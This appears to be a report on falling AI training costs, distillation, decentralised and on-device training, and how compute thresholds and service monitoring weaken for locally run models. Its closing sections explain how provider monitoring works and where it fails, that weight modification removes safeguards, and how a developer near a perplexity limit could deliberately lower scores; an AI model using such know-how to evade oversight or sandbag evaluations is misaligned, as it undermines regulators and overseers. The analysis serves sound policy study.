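Falling prices are another measure of the same progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest market price per token, so longer reasoning raised the cost. The price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep profit margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline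 was about threefold a year.

The price of reaching the highest band of scores on the GPQA science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs may explain the faster fall for the highest band. If distillation is the main reason, the price of a capability falls fastest while it is new, as smaller models learn from the large ones that first achieved it. But the pattern does not prove that distillation is the main reason, because the weakest models were already cheap and competition may have reduced prices more at the top.

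| What falls | Period | Fall per year | Includes distilled models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute for the same score, in small experiments (Patel and Han) | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | No |
| Training compute for the same capability (Ho and colleagues) | To late 2025 | 6 times (range 1–50) | No |
| Lowest training compute at each benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | Yes |
| Price of the same benchmark score (*The Price of Progress*) | 2024–2025 | 5–10 times | Yes |

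Estimates that include distillation are the right ones for predicting how soon a cheap model will match today's best, but they are a poor guide to what small models could achieve without new teacher models.

### Gains that may need scale

Better methods might also help small training runs less than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this scale. When they added rough estimates from other research for better data, tokens and mixture-of-experts designs,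 the total gain was still less than 100 times.

The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance that both had to reach. When extrapolated to a typical large compute budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the combined gain from all the methods is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from the switch to transformers and the move from OpenAI's scaling rule to Chinchilla's, both of which help more at larger scale.

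These are long extrapolations, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the 22,000-fold estimate, found that changes in the slope of the scaling laws made a negligible contribution. But it relied on published models, and compute and methods improved together over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues avoid that problem, but only at a very small scale.

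"Small scale" in this research means little training compute, not few parameters. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 18 times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation. A company that trains a phone model in a data centre can therefore benefit from methods that work best at large scale, though a university or an individual with a few graphics cards may not.

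Patel and Han's results are more encouraging for small models, because most of the gains in their small experiments came from better data. Their 2019 collection contained only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The best recent collections draw on the whole web and filter it with software trained to predict which pages will improve a model. Building such a collection doesn't require a frontier teacher. Better data and better recipes also helped largely independently, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

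Patel and Han argue that careful filtering matters most for small models, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model can learn from almost any useful text, and strict filtering would leave it with too little. An overtrained phone model falls between the two, since it has limited capacity but still needs trillions of tokens. Patel and Han also think better model recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that such small experiments could not measure.

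### If frontier training stopped

Suppose nobody trained another frontier model, but developers could still train small models and use all the existing large ones as teachers. Small models would keep improving for a while because they have not yet caught up. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card have lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so at their present pace they would need about that long to match the last frontier models. The densing law implies that models that fit on a phone would need about two years.

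Several findings suggest that progress in small models would slow sharply if large training runs stopped. Developers would have no stronger model to learn from, so much of their fast catch-up progress would end. They might also miss better methods whose advantages appear only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of these methods could look worse at small scale, so nobody would pursue them.

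*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods favoured large scale but suggests that this may be because developers were scaling up at the time. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs.

Better teachers may also matter less than they seem to. A phone-sized model may be unable to benefit from a stronger frontier teacher because of the capacity gap. A student can also outperform its teacher. In the experiments with Qwen3 models, a student with 0.6 billion parameters eventually beat its 8-billion-parameter teacher's score of 64.5% on a set of logic puzzles. The older distillation method in the same comparison left the student below its teacher.

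Small models can also improve large ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares a small model before and after RL and shifts a larger model's probabilities in the same direction. RL on the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 160 hours on 32 chips, half as long as RL on the 7-billion-parameter model, and the transfer took four hours on eight chips. The larger model performed better after the transfer than after direct RL. In a similar test with Qwen3, transferring the gains from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a 4-billion-parameter one matched direct RL, at 63.5% on AIME 2025.

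These results show that new skills can come from practice at small scale, at least where software can check the answers, but not that small models can do without large ones altogether. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models in the transfer experiment were both distilled versions of DeepSeek R1, and the logic puzzles are a narrow test.

Companies' restrictions on distillation are further, though ambiguous, evidence that small models depend on large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models, and OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning of its reasoning models. These restrictions suggest that the companies think their output would help competitors catch up, but there could also be ordinary commercial reasons, such as making products harder to copy. Customers normally see only text, not the probabilities for the whole vocabulary,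 so distilling from a closed model provides less information per token than Google or Alibaba can get by distilling from their own models.

Open-weight models nevertheless trail closed ones by only about four months on the ECI. Either the restrictions on distillation are easy to get around, or other developers can make most of the progress without copying closed models. One could test this by checking whether the lag grows after a company effectively blocks distillation. If it did, dependence on frontier models would be stronger than the capacity gap and the RL experiments suggest. For now, developers can still use large open-weight models as teachers.

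Ho and colleagues' estimates allow a rough guess at the pace of progress after the catch-up period. Their capability score has risen by about 0.55 a year at the frontier. With training compute held constant, they estimate that better methods would raise it by about 0.3 a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. That is a little over half the present pace, with a range from less than a fifth to about nine tenths. This guess assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements as quickly as they did when their compute for experiments was growing every year.

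Progress in small models would most plausibly slow after one or two years rather than stop. They would probably keep improving longest at mathematics and programming, because developers can use RL there without a stronger teacher. Their factual knowledge would improve least, since it has hardly improved at a fixed model size even as frontier models have advanced.

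## Whether training can be spread over the internet or over devices

Even if small models could keep improving without frontier teachers, someone would still have to train them, and so far that has taken a data centre. The term "decentralised training" covers three alternatives to training in a single data centre. One company can train a model across several of its own data centres, many owners can pool their chips over the internet, or phones and laptops can do some of the training on data their owners produce. Linking data centres spreads out the demand for electricity but leaves one company in charge, so only the other two could move control away from the centre.

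### One company, many sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sets out a design for a training run that would use 10 gigawatts, more than almost any single place in the United States could supply. The design puts data centres next to 23 existing gas power stations, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 km of optical fibre. Together, the data centres could do about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

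Each site would process part of every batch of text, and the sites would then combine their adjustments to the model. For example, a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, would need 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites would have to combine their adjustments in about a quarter of a second per update.

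Distance is not a serious obstacle, because a signal travels 4,800 km of fibre in 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is harder to handle. Neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable. Even so, the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The example is deliberately demanding. It uses five times the effective stock of web text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated, and a real run would probably spend much of its compute on RL and synthetic data, which are easier to divide between sites. Google has trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

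Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power. Long-distance links can fail, and they need permits in every state they cross. But if linking sites is this cheap, a shortage of power in any one place is unlikely to stop central training from growing.

### Training over a home connection

Ordinary internet connections are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) illustrates the problem with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 235,000 updates at 63 million tokens per batch. Suppose each participating computer, or node, has to send and receive a 32-bit adjustment for every parameter after each batch, at 60 megabits a second:

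time per update = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

The simplest remedy is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each node trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The nodes then compare their new parameters with the ones they started from and average the differences. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, gives the formula:

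Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

M is the number of nodes, θ_start is the shared set of parameters at the start of the round, and θ_m is node m's version at the end. The software treats Δ as one large adjustment and applies it with momentum, so part of each adjustment carries over into the next. This produces a much better model than averaging the copies. Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of performance.

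Nodes can also send smaller messages by rounding each value to four bits instead of 32, or by sending only the largest values. Both methods lose information, so each node usually keeps what it left out and adds it to a later message. The table shows how much these methods would reduce the 5,000-year figure if their savings multiplied.

| Method | Time spent communicating |
|---|---|
| Full exchange after every batch | 5,000 years |
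| Exchange after every 500 batches | 10 years |
| The same, with 4-bit values | 15 months |
| The same, sending only a quarter of the values | 4 months |

The last figure is slightly too low because it leaves out the data a node must send to identify which values it is transmitting. Nobody has shown that all these savings work together on a model of this size.

Much of the remaining communication can happen while the nodes are training. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times. A node sends one fragment, continues training and merges the result a few steps later. This avoids a long pause and a peak in traffic.

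All of these methods still require every node to hold the whole model. Pipeline splitting removes this requirement by giving each node only a few layers. Each node runs the text through its layers, then passes the intermediate results to a node that holds the next layers. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the size of these results but roughly quadruples the arithmetic, so larger models spend a smaller share of their time communicating. Pluralis Research, a company that works on this approach, compresses the results about 100-fold.

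Another way to save memory is to give each node only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a 2-billion-parameter model this way on 16 separate 48 GB chips.

RL is easier to distribute than pretraining because most of its chip time goes into generating attempts at problems, which nodes can do independently. In asynchronous RL, nodes use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest parameters before starting the next attempt.

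Adding nodes makes DiLoCo less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight reduces performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model. This estimate extrapolates far beyond eight nodes, so the true penalty could be quite different.

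Better methods for slow connections also help companies with large data centres. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo so that a failed chip would not hold up a whole cluster. If each chip failed once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million would have a failure about every 13 seconds. In Google's simulation, a single tightly connected system spent 40% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Dividing it into 16 groups that trained independently between exchanges raised this to 86%. Progress in these methods therefore may not help pooled chips catch up with the frontier.

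### What pooled training has produced

The table lists four of the main pretraining runs over the internet. Its figures come from Epoch AI, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant are estimates from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Contributors |
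|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s in total |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant 72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | About 17 nodes at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 330 nodes over the run, mostly with gaming or workstation cards |

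Pluralis had trained an 8-billion-parameter model over slow connections by the end of 2025. INTELLECT-2 is not in the table because it applied RL to an existing model, QwQ-32B. More than 800 nodes contributed, and the ones generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Its developer, Prime Intellect, then used centralised training for a larger RL run, INTELLECT-3.

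Covenant 72B is the strongest evidence that pooled training can produce a reasonably good model. Lidin and colleagues had each node train for 20 minutes, then exchange compressed adjustments. From each block of 4,096 values, a node sent only the 64 largest, or one in 64. Each value sent took 14 bits (two for the value and 12 for its position) instead of the uncompressed 32, so the messages were about 146 times smaller (64 × 32/14).

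Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were in use 94.5% of the time. This seems too fast for the connection they describe. A compressed message from this model is about 2 GB, and each of the 20 nodes has to download 19 of them. At the stated limit of 500 megabits a second, that would take about ten minutes. Perhaps the limit applied to each of a node's eight chips, in which case the run depended on much better connections than most homes have.

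The finished model performed about as well as models trained in data centres with similar compute. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.5% for K2, a centrally trained model with 65 billion parameters. K2 did better on several other tests, and the two used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. But if that effect had been severe, it would probably have shown in the scores. Consilience, by contrast, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve.

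Covenant is nevertheless a weak model by current standards. *ImportAI 449* compares its performance with that of LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant's chat version scored 40.9% on MMLU Pro. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored 52% on the same test a year earlier, though not necessarily under the same conditions.

The organisers let anyone join, but each node needed a server with eight of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. To deal with careless or dishonest contributors, a validator tested whether each submission reduced the model's loss, and whether it helped more on the data assigned to that node than on other data. The second test made it harder to copy someone else's work. On average, about 24 nodes submitted adjustments in each round, and the system used those of 17.

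Pluralis-8B came closer to training on people's own computers. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, and gaming cards made up more than half of their nodes. When many left at once, the loss rose briefly and then recovered. Avraham and colleagues report that the network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available compute as a cluster of H100s would have.

But the network was small. Its chips had the combined peak speed of about 40 H100s, so at 63% efficiency they did the work of roughly 25, or about three data-centre servers. Pluralis supplied all the machines for the first and last parts of the model, which accounted for 30% of the computing power, and some of the machines for the rest.

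The run had enough contributors, at least at this scale. It admitted about 60 at a time, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join never got in. Pluralis could have added machines to the slowest part of the model, but decided against it because more copies would have drifted further apart and slowed learning.

The training loss stayed close to that of a central run, but Avraham and colleagues used the same compression and infrequent averaging in both runs. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but it does not test the whole method against ordinary training. The central run also covered less than half as many steps as the distributed one.

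A third project in 2026 did not need to combine adjustments. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants each trained their own version of the current best model, and a new version replaced that model if its loss was reliably lower. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests over 70 days. This method requires little communication during training, but most of the challengers' work never reaches the final model.

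### How large the networks could become

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralised ones. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long and does not expect decentralised training to catch up this decade.

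The runs of 2026 suggest that growth has slowed. Growth of 20-fold a year would bring the largest decentralised run to about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant 72B used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, no more than the upper end of Epoch AI's range for 2025, and the later runs trained much smaller models. If the frontier has kept to its trend and reached 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap is now about 4,000-fold. One year is a short period for such an uneven trend, and a single large run could change this conclusion.

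The difficulty of finding enough chips may limit these networks more than bandwidth does. To reduce communication, INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and eight-bit values. Epoch AI calculates that four-bit values and sparser messages would allow a model eight times larger, and overlapping communication with training would double its size again. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model 16 times larger takes 256 times as much compute, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

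A lot of hardware is outside any one company's control. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest data centre held less than 2%. But most of these chips already have paying users, and their owners would need a reason to lend them to a shared project.

Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing time to simulate proteins, is one guide to how much computing power people might contribute. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, more than 30 times the rate implied by Covenant's published figures. At that speed, a 100-day run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4.

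In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis argues that a network that paid its contributors could assemble far more computing power than any company and might therefore train the best models. Long points to Bitcoin, whose miners used an average of about 17 GW in 2022.

Epoch AI gets a much lower ceiling from Bitcoin when it compares equipment cost instead of electricity use. It values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the cost of a 1 GW AI data centre, which could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Cost is the more useful comparison because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines, and mining machines cannot train a language model. Even this ceiling may be too high, because nodes training one model have to keep exchanging results, while Bitcoin miners and Folding@home volunteers work on largely independent tasks.

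A network also needs a way to pay its contributors. Pluralis's answer is to divide the model so that no participant ever holds all of it. Users would then have to go through the network, and the contributors could share the income. This depends on the model being good enough for people to pay for it, and far more capable open-weight models are already free to download.

Researchers also disagree about how serious the practical obstacles are. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can solve the problems of unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants, and the Pluralis run supports this on a small scale. Luo, Cai and colleagues are more cautious in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026). They built a system for connecting university clusters and found that firewalls block incoming connections, software versions conflict, and chips that use different number formats can corrupt a combined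 adjustment without producing an error message. The largest model in their experiments had about a billion parameters.

### Training on phones and laptops

Phones are the most widespread computers. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* that the phones produced from 2020 to 2024 could together perform 9.3 × 10²¹ operations a second. By their count, DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 data-centre chips could together perform about 121,000 trillion operations a second. A recent iPhone can perform about 2 trillion, so 60,723 of them would match those chips if they could work together perfectly.

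That number is probably too low even before allowing for communication. It is based on the data-centre chips' speed for 32-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek trained largely with eight-bit numbers, which such chips process more than 30 times as fast. Phones are also faster at low precision, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that phone chips are designed mainly for inference.

Memory is a more basic problem. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters needs about 16 GB, more than an iPhone 18 Pro has. DeepSeek-V3 would need almost 11 terabytes. If each phone could spare 4 GB, a single copy would fill about 2,700 phones, and one of its 61 layers would take up more than 40. The phones sharing a layer would have to exchange results constantly, and pipeline splitting would not reduce that traffic because it reduces only the traffic between layers.

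A phone is also available for only part of the day. In the Pluralis run, a new node had to synchronise for 500 steps before its work counted, which took nearly seven hours at the network's usual speed. A phone that joined while charging overnight would have about an hour left to contribute. Each node also needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. No phone and few laptops meet these requirements.

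Slow uploads are less of an obstacle for small models. Uploading a full set of 32-bit adjustments for a billion parameters would take about nine minutes at 60 megabits a second, but Covenant's compression would reduce this to about four seconds. Personal devices still have less dependable connections than servers. Luo and colleagues note that devices on mobile networks often change their internet addresses and that wireless links fade. A server can stay connected for weeks, so pooling servers avoids most of these interruptions.

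Shen and colleagues concede that training a large language model on small devices is still an open problem. They suggest training a small model on each device and merging them into a much larger one, or letting all the devices in a home act as a single cluster. They don't demonstrate either approach with a large language model. Some of the on-device training they cite used only 256 kilobytes of memory, enough for a few hundred thousand parameters at most.

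Their stronger argument is that devices hold data that companies can't easily collect. They estimate that smartphones produced 33.1 exabytes (33.1 billion gigabytes) of data over five years. They assume about 1 GB per device, and the estimate measures the volume of data, not how much of it is useful training text. Villalobos and colleagues found that even all private messages and social media would do little to relieve the shortage of text. Private data is probably more valuable for specialised work, such as learning from hospital records.

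Federated learning trains a model on such data without gathering it in one place. A server sends the current model to many devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the adjustments they send back. DiLoCo works in much the same way, but its nodes can all draw on similar text. In federated learning, one person's data may differ greatly from another's, so the copies of the model drift apart more quickly. The usual version also requires every device to hold and train the whole model, which limits phones to small models.

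Federated learning may also do little to decentralise control. The raw data stays with its owners, but whoever runs the server chooses the model, decides which devices take part and combines their updates. A phone maker, for example, could use federated learning to improve its own model.

Personal fine-tuning, where a device adapts its own copy of a finished model, is more practical. A common method, LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For example, instead of adjusting all 16.8 million numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 table, the software trains two tables of 4,096 by 8, about 65,000 numbers in total, and adds their product to the original. The device still needs memory for the frozen model and the intermediate results of training, so this is easier on a laptop or gaming computer than on a phone.

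A personal model can learn its owner's vocabulary, writing style or way of filing documents from relatively few examples. It is unlikely to gain much general ability this way, because one person's data is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. What it learns stays on the device unless the owner shares it.

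## What happens to oversight when models run on devices

Governments and companies can intervene at several points between the sale of a chip and a model's answer to a user's question. When a model runs on a machine its developer can't reach, legal duties attached to training still apply, but most of the controls that apply to a hosted service no longer work.

The table compares three arrangements. The last column describes a model such as Apple's, which runs on the phone but is part of an operating system that the company can update.

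| Point of oversight | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded open-weight model | Model built into a phone's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties set by training compute | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, but phone models fall far below the threshold |
| Testing before release | Yes, and the developer can fix what it missed | Yes, but later fixes don't reach existing copies | Yes, before each update |
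| Monitoring use and suspending accounts | Yes | No | Only for requests that go to a server |
| Correction or withdrawal | Yes | Only for future downloads | Yes, through updates |
| Control of chips | Yes, for training and use | Yes for training and large-scale use, no for a single copy | Yes for training, hardly for use |

### Laws that count training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act exempts open-source developers from some of its other duties, but not from these.

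California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the New York law requires developers above the threshold to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year.

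California requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as New York, but gives developers 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that a developer in New York must alert the police or another public-safety authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits and takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

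By 2 December, Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law, and whether it should override the states was under debate (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The bill's first version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but in November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

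None of the state duties depends on where the finished model runs. A developer that gives away a model above the threshold must publish the same report as one that sells access to it. But the duties bind only the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use or host other people's models are not "frontier developers" under the RAISE Act. The Act therefore places no duties on a business that runs a trillion-parameter open-weight model on rented servers.

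Incident reporting also depends on what the developer knows. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. A company that hosts a model can find such facts in its logs. If someone misuses a downloaded copy offline, the developer will hear about it only from a victim, a researcher or the police. New York will let the public report suspected incidents directly to the state, which may reveal some of these cases.

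The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer can comply within hours if the model is hosted. If the model is open-weight, the developer can take down the official download page, but people who already have the file can keep using and sharing it.

### What only a service can do

If testing misses a problem in a hosted model, the company can add a filter or retrain the model after release. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer change every copy, so its testers have to anticipate before release what other people might do with the model for years afterwards, using tools that don't exist yet. People can also remove the safeguards built in during training by modifying the weights.

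Monitoring often works by combining evidence that means little on its own. One request for a program that tries passwords could come from a student or a company checking its own security. Hundreds of such requests from twenty new accounts, all aimed at the same bank, are more suspicious. A provider can notice this pattern because it sees all the accounts, and it can then suspend them. When the model runs on private machines, the same requests leave no shared record in which anyone could notice the pattern.

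Other organisations can replace part of this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggests that companies renting out computing power could check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. Amazon's cloud business has dropped a customer before, when it stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021. These measures work for models on rented servers, including most copies of the largest open-weight models, but not for models running on a laptop.

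A phone maker could monitor a local model by adding software that checks prompts on the device. Many people would consider that spying, and anyone determined to avoid it could run a different model on a laptop.

Controlling chips still matters after a model is released, because one copy on a laptop can do only a limited amount of work. Running 1,000 copies on separate gaming cards would cost about $2.5 million at the 2025 price and require 575 kilowatts of power. Batching would reduce the number of cards, but an operation of that size would still be far easier to run in a data centre. For this reason, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that releasing a model's weights is not the same as spreading its capabilities on a large scale.

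Governments don't have complete control of the chips either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, faces allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and that members of Congress are pressing for tighter export controls. Such controls can slow the training of rival frontier models, but they do little to stop people running a finished model on a graphics card already in their desktop.

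### Why compute thresholds weaken

Models that fit on personal devices are far below the legal thresholds. Training Gemma 3 12B took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twelfth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one. To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a model of that size, Google would have had to train it on about 1,400 trillion tokens, more than three times the effective stock of text on the web.

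A model that runs on a device may get much of its ability from a larger "teacher" model through distillation. New York counts the compute used for the original training and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes, according to National Law Review. This list doesn't include the training of a separate teacher, so probably only the distilled model's own compute counts. The teacher's developer still has duties for it if it is above the threshold, but someone else who distils it may have none.

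Better methods also eventually let developers reproduce today's frontier capabilities with less compute than the thresholds. If the largest training run now uses 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, another developer could reproduce that run's capabilities with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about 20 months, and with less than 10²⁵ after three years. At the faster catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold a year, the compute needed would fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in nine to thirteen months. Meanwhile, as companies spend more on training, more of them cross the thresholds. Legislators would have to keep revising the thresholds to cover the developers they had in mind.

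DeepSeek-V3 shows how a strong model can fall below the thresholds even if its developer isn't trying to evade them. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet DeepSeek built R1 on it. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. In California, a state agency will review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

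Reasoning models weaken the link between pretraining compute and capability even at the frontier. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but it took less compute than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning counts towards New York's total, but test-time compute does not, because it is used when the user runs the trained model. Epoch AI once roughly estimated that step-by-step reasoning is worth about ten times the training compute. If so, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train could perform like one that took 2 × 10²⁶.

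Whoever runs a local model also decides how long it reasons. With a gaming graphics card, a user can run the model on one problem all night, or have it make hundreds of attempts and keep the one that passes a check. A pre-release test that gives the model only a few minutes may therefore underestimate what users will get from it. Even with more time, testers can't match the combined effort of everyone who downloads the model.

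Training compute still helps regulators identify the few companies with the largest training runs. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and measuring it doesn't require agreement on what counts as intelligence. Training compute is much less useful for deciding which finished models are safe to distribute.

### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring the model instead of the work that went into it. Besides publishing the log-perplexity of its own base models, OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would stop at the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI systems, then agree on the next limit. OpenAI's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs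 of trouble.

OpenAI sees the issue as urgent partly because AI systems may soon make many discoveries about pretraining, conceivably as early as 2027. It doubts that research on alignment and monitoring could keep up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal doesn't set a first limit or a date.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a threshold when methods are improving quickly. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model's FLOP count falls but its perplexity doesn't change. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks perplexity is much better than compute for this reason, though not necessarily the right measure. Developers can also calculate perplexity during training, before the model becomes a product.

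But perplexity doesn't capture gains made after pretraining, which compute thresholds also capture poorly. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's log-perplexity, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to GPT-5.2, because that progress came after pretraining. A small model on a laptop could also improve a great deal through post-training without approaching the limit.

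O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that a model's skill at predicting text doesn't reveal what it will do as an agent with access to other systems. He would instead test which tasks it can complete in an isolated environment, and whether it respects the limits on its access. These tests are more informative about present dangers, but less help with abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which worry OpenAI most.

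A common limit would also need a common test, because companies use different vocabularies and training data, which makes their models' scores hard to compare. As a start, thezvi suggests using the change between models from the same company, which does not require comparing companies' scores. Measuring in bits per byte would remove the effect of vocabulary but not that of training data. Equal steps in the limit would not mean equal steps in ability, because nobody knows the lowest possible score, and OpenAI expects small gains near it to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

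Companies usually want their models to score well on benchmarks, but a company close to a limit would want its model to score lower. If the test consisted of code, the company could leave some code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage that the limit didn't cover. An outside evaluator would therefore need access to the training records as well as the final score.

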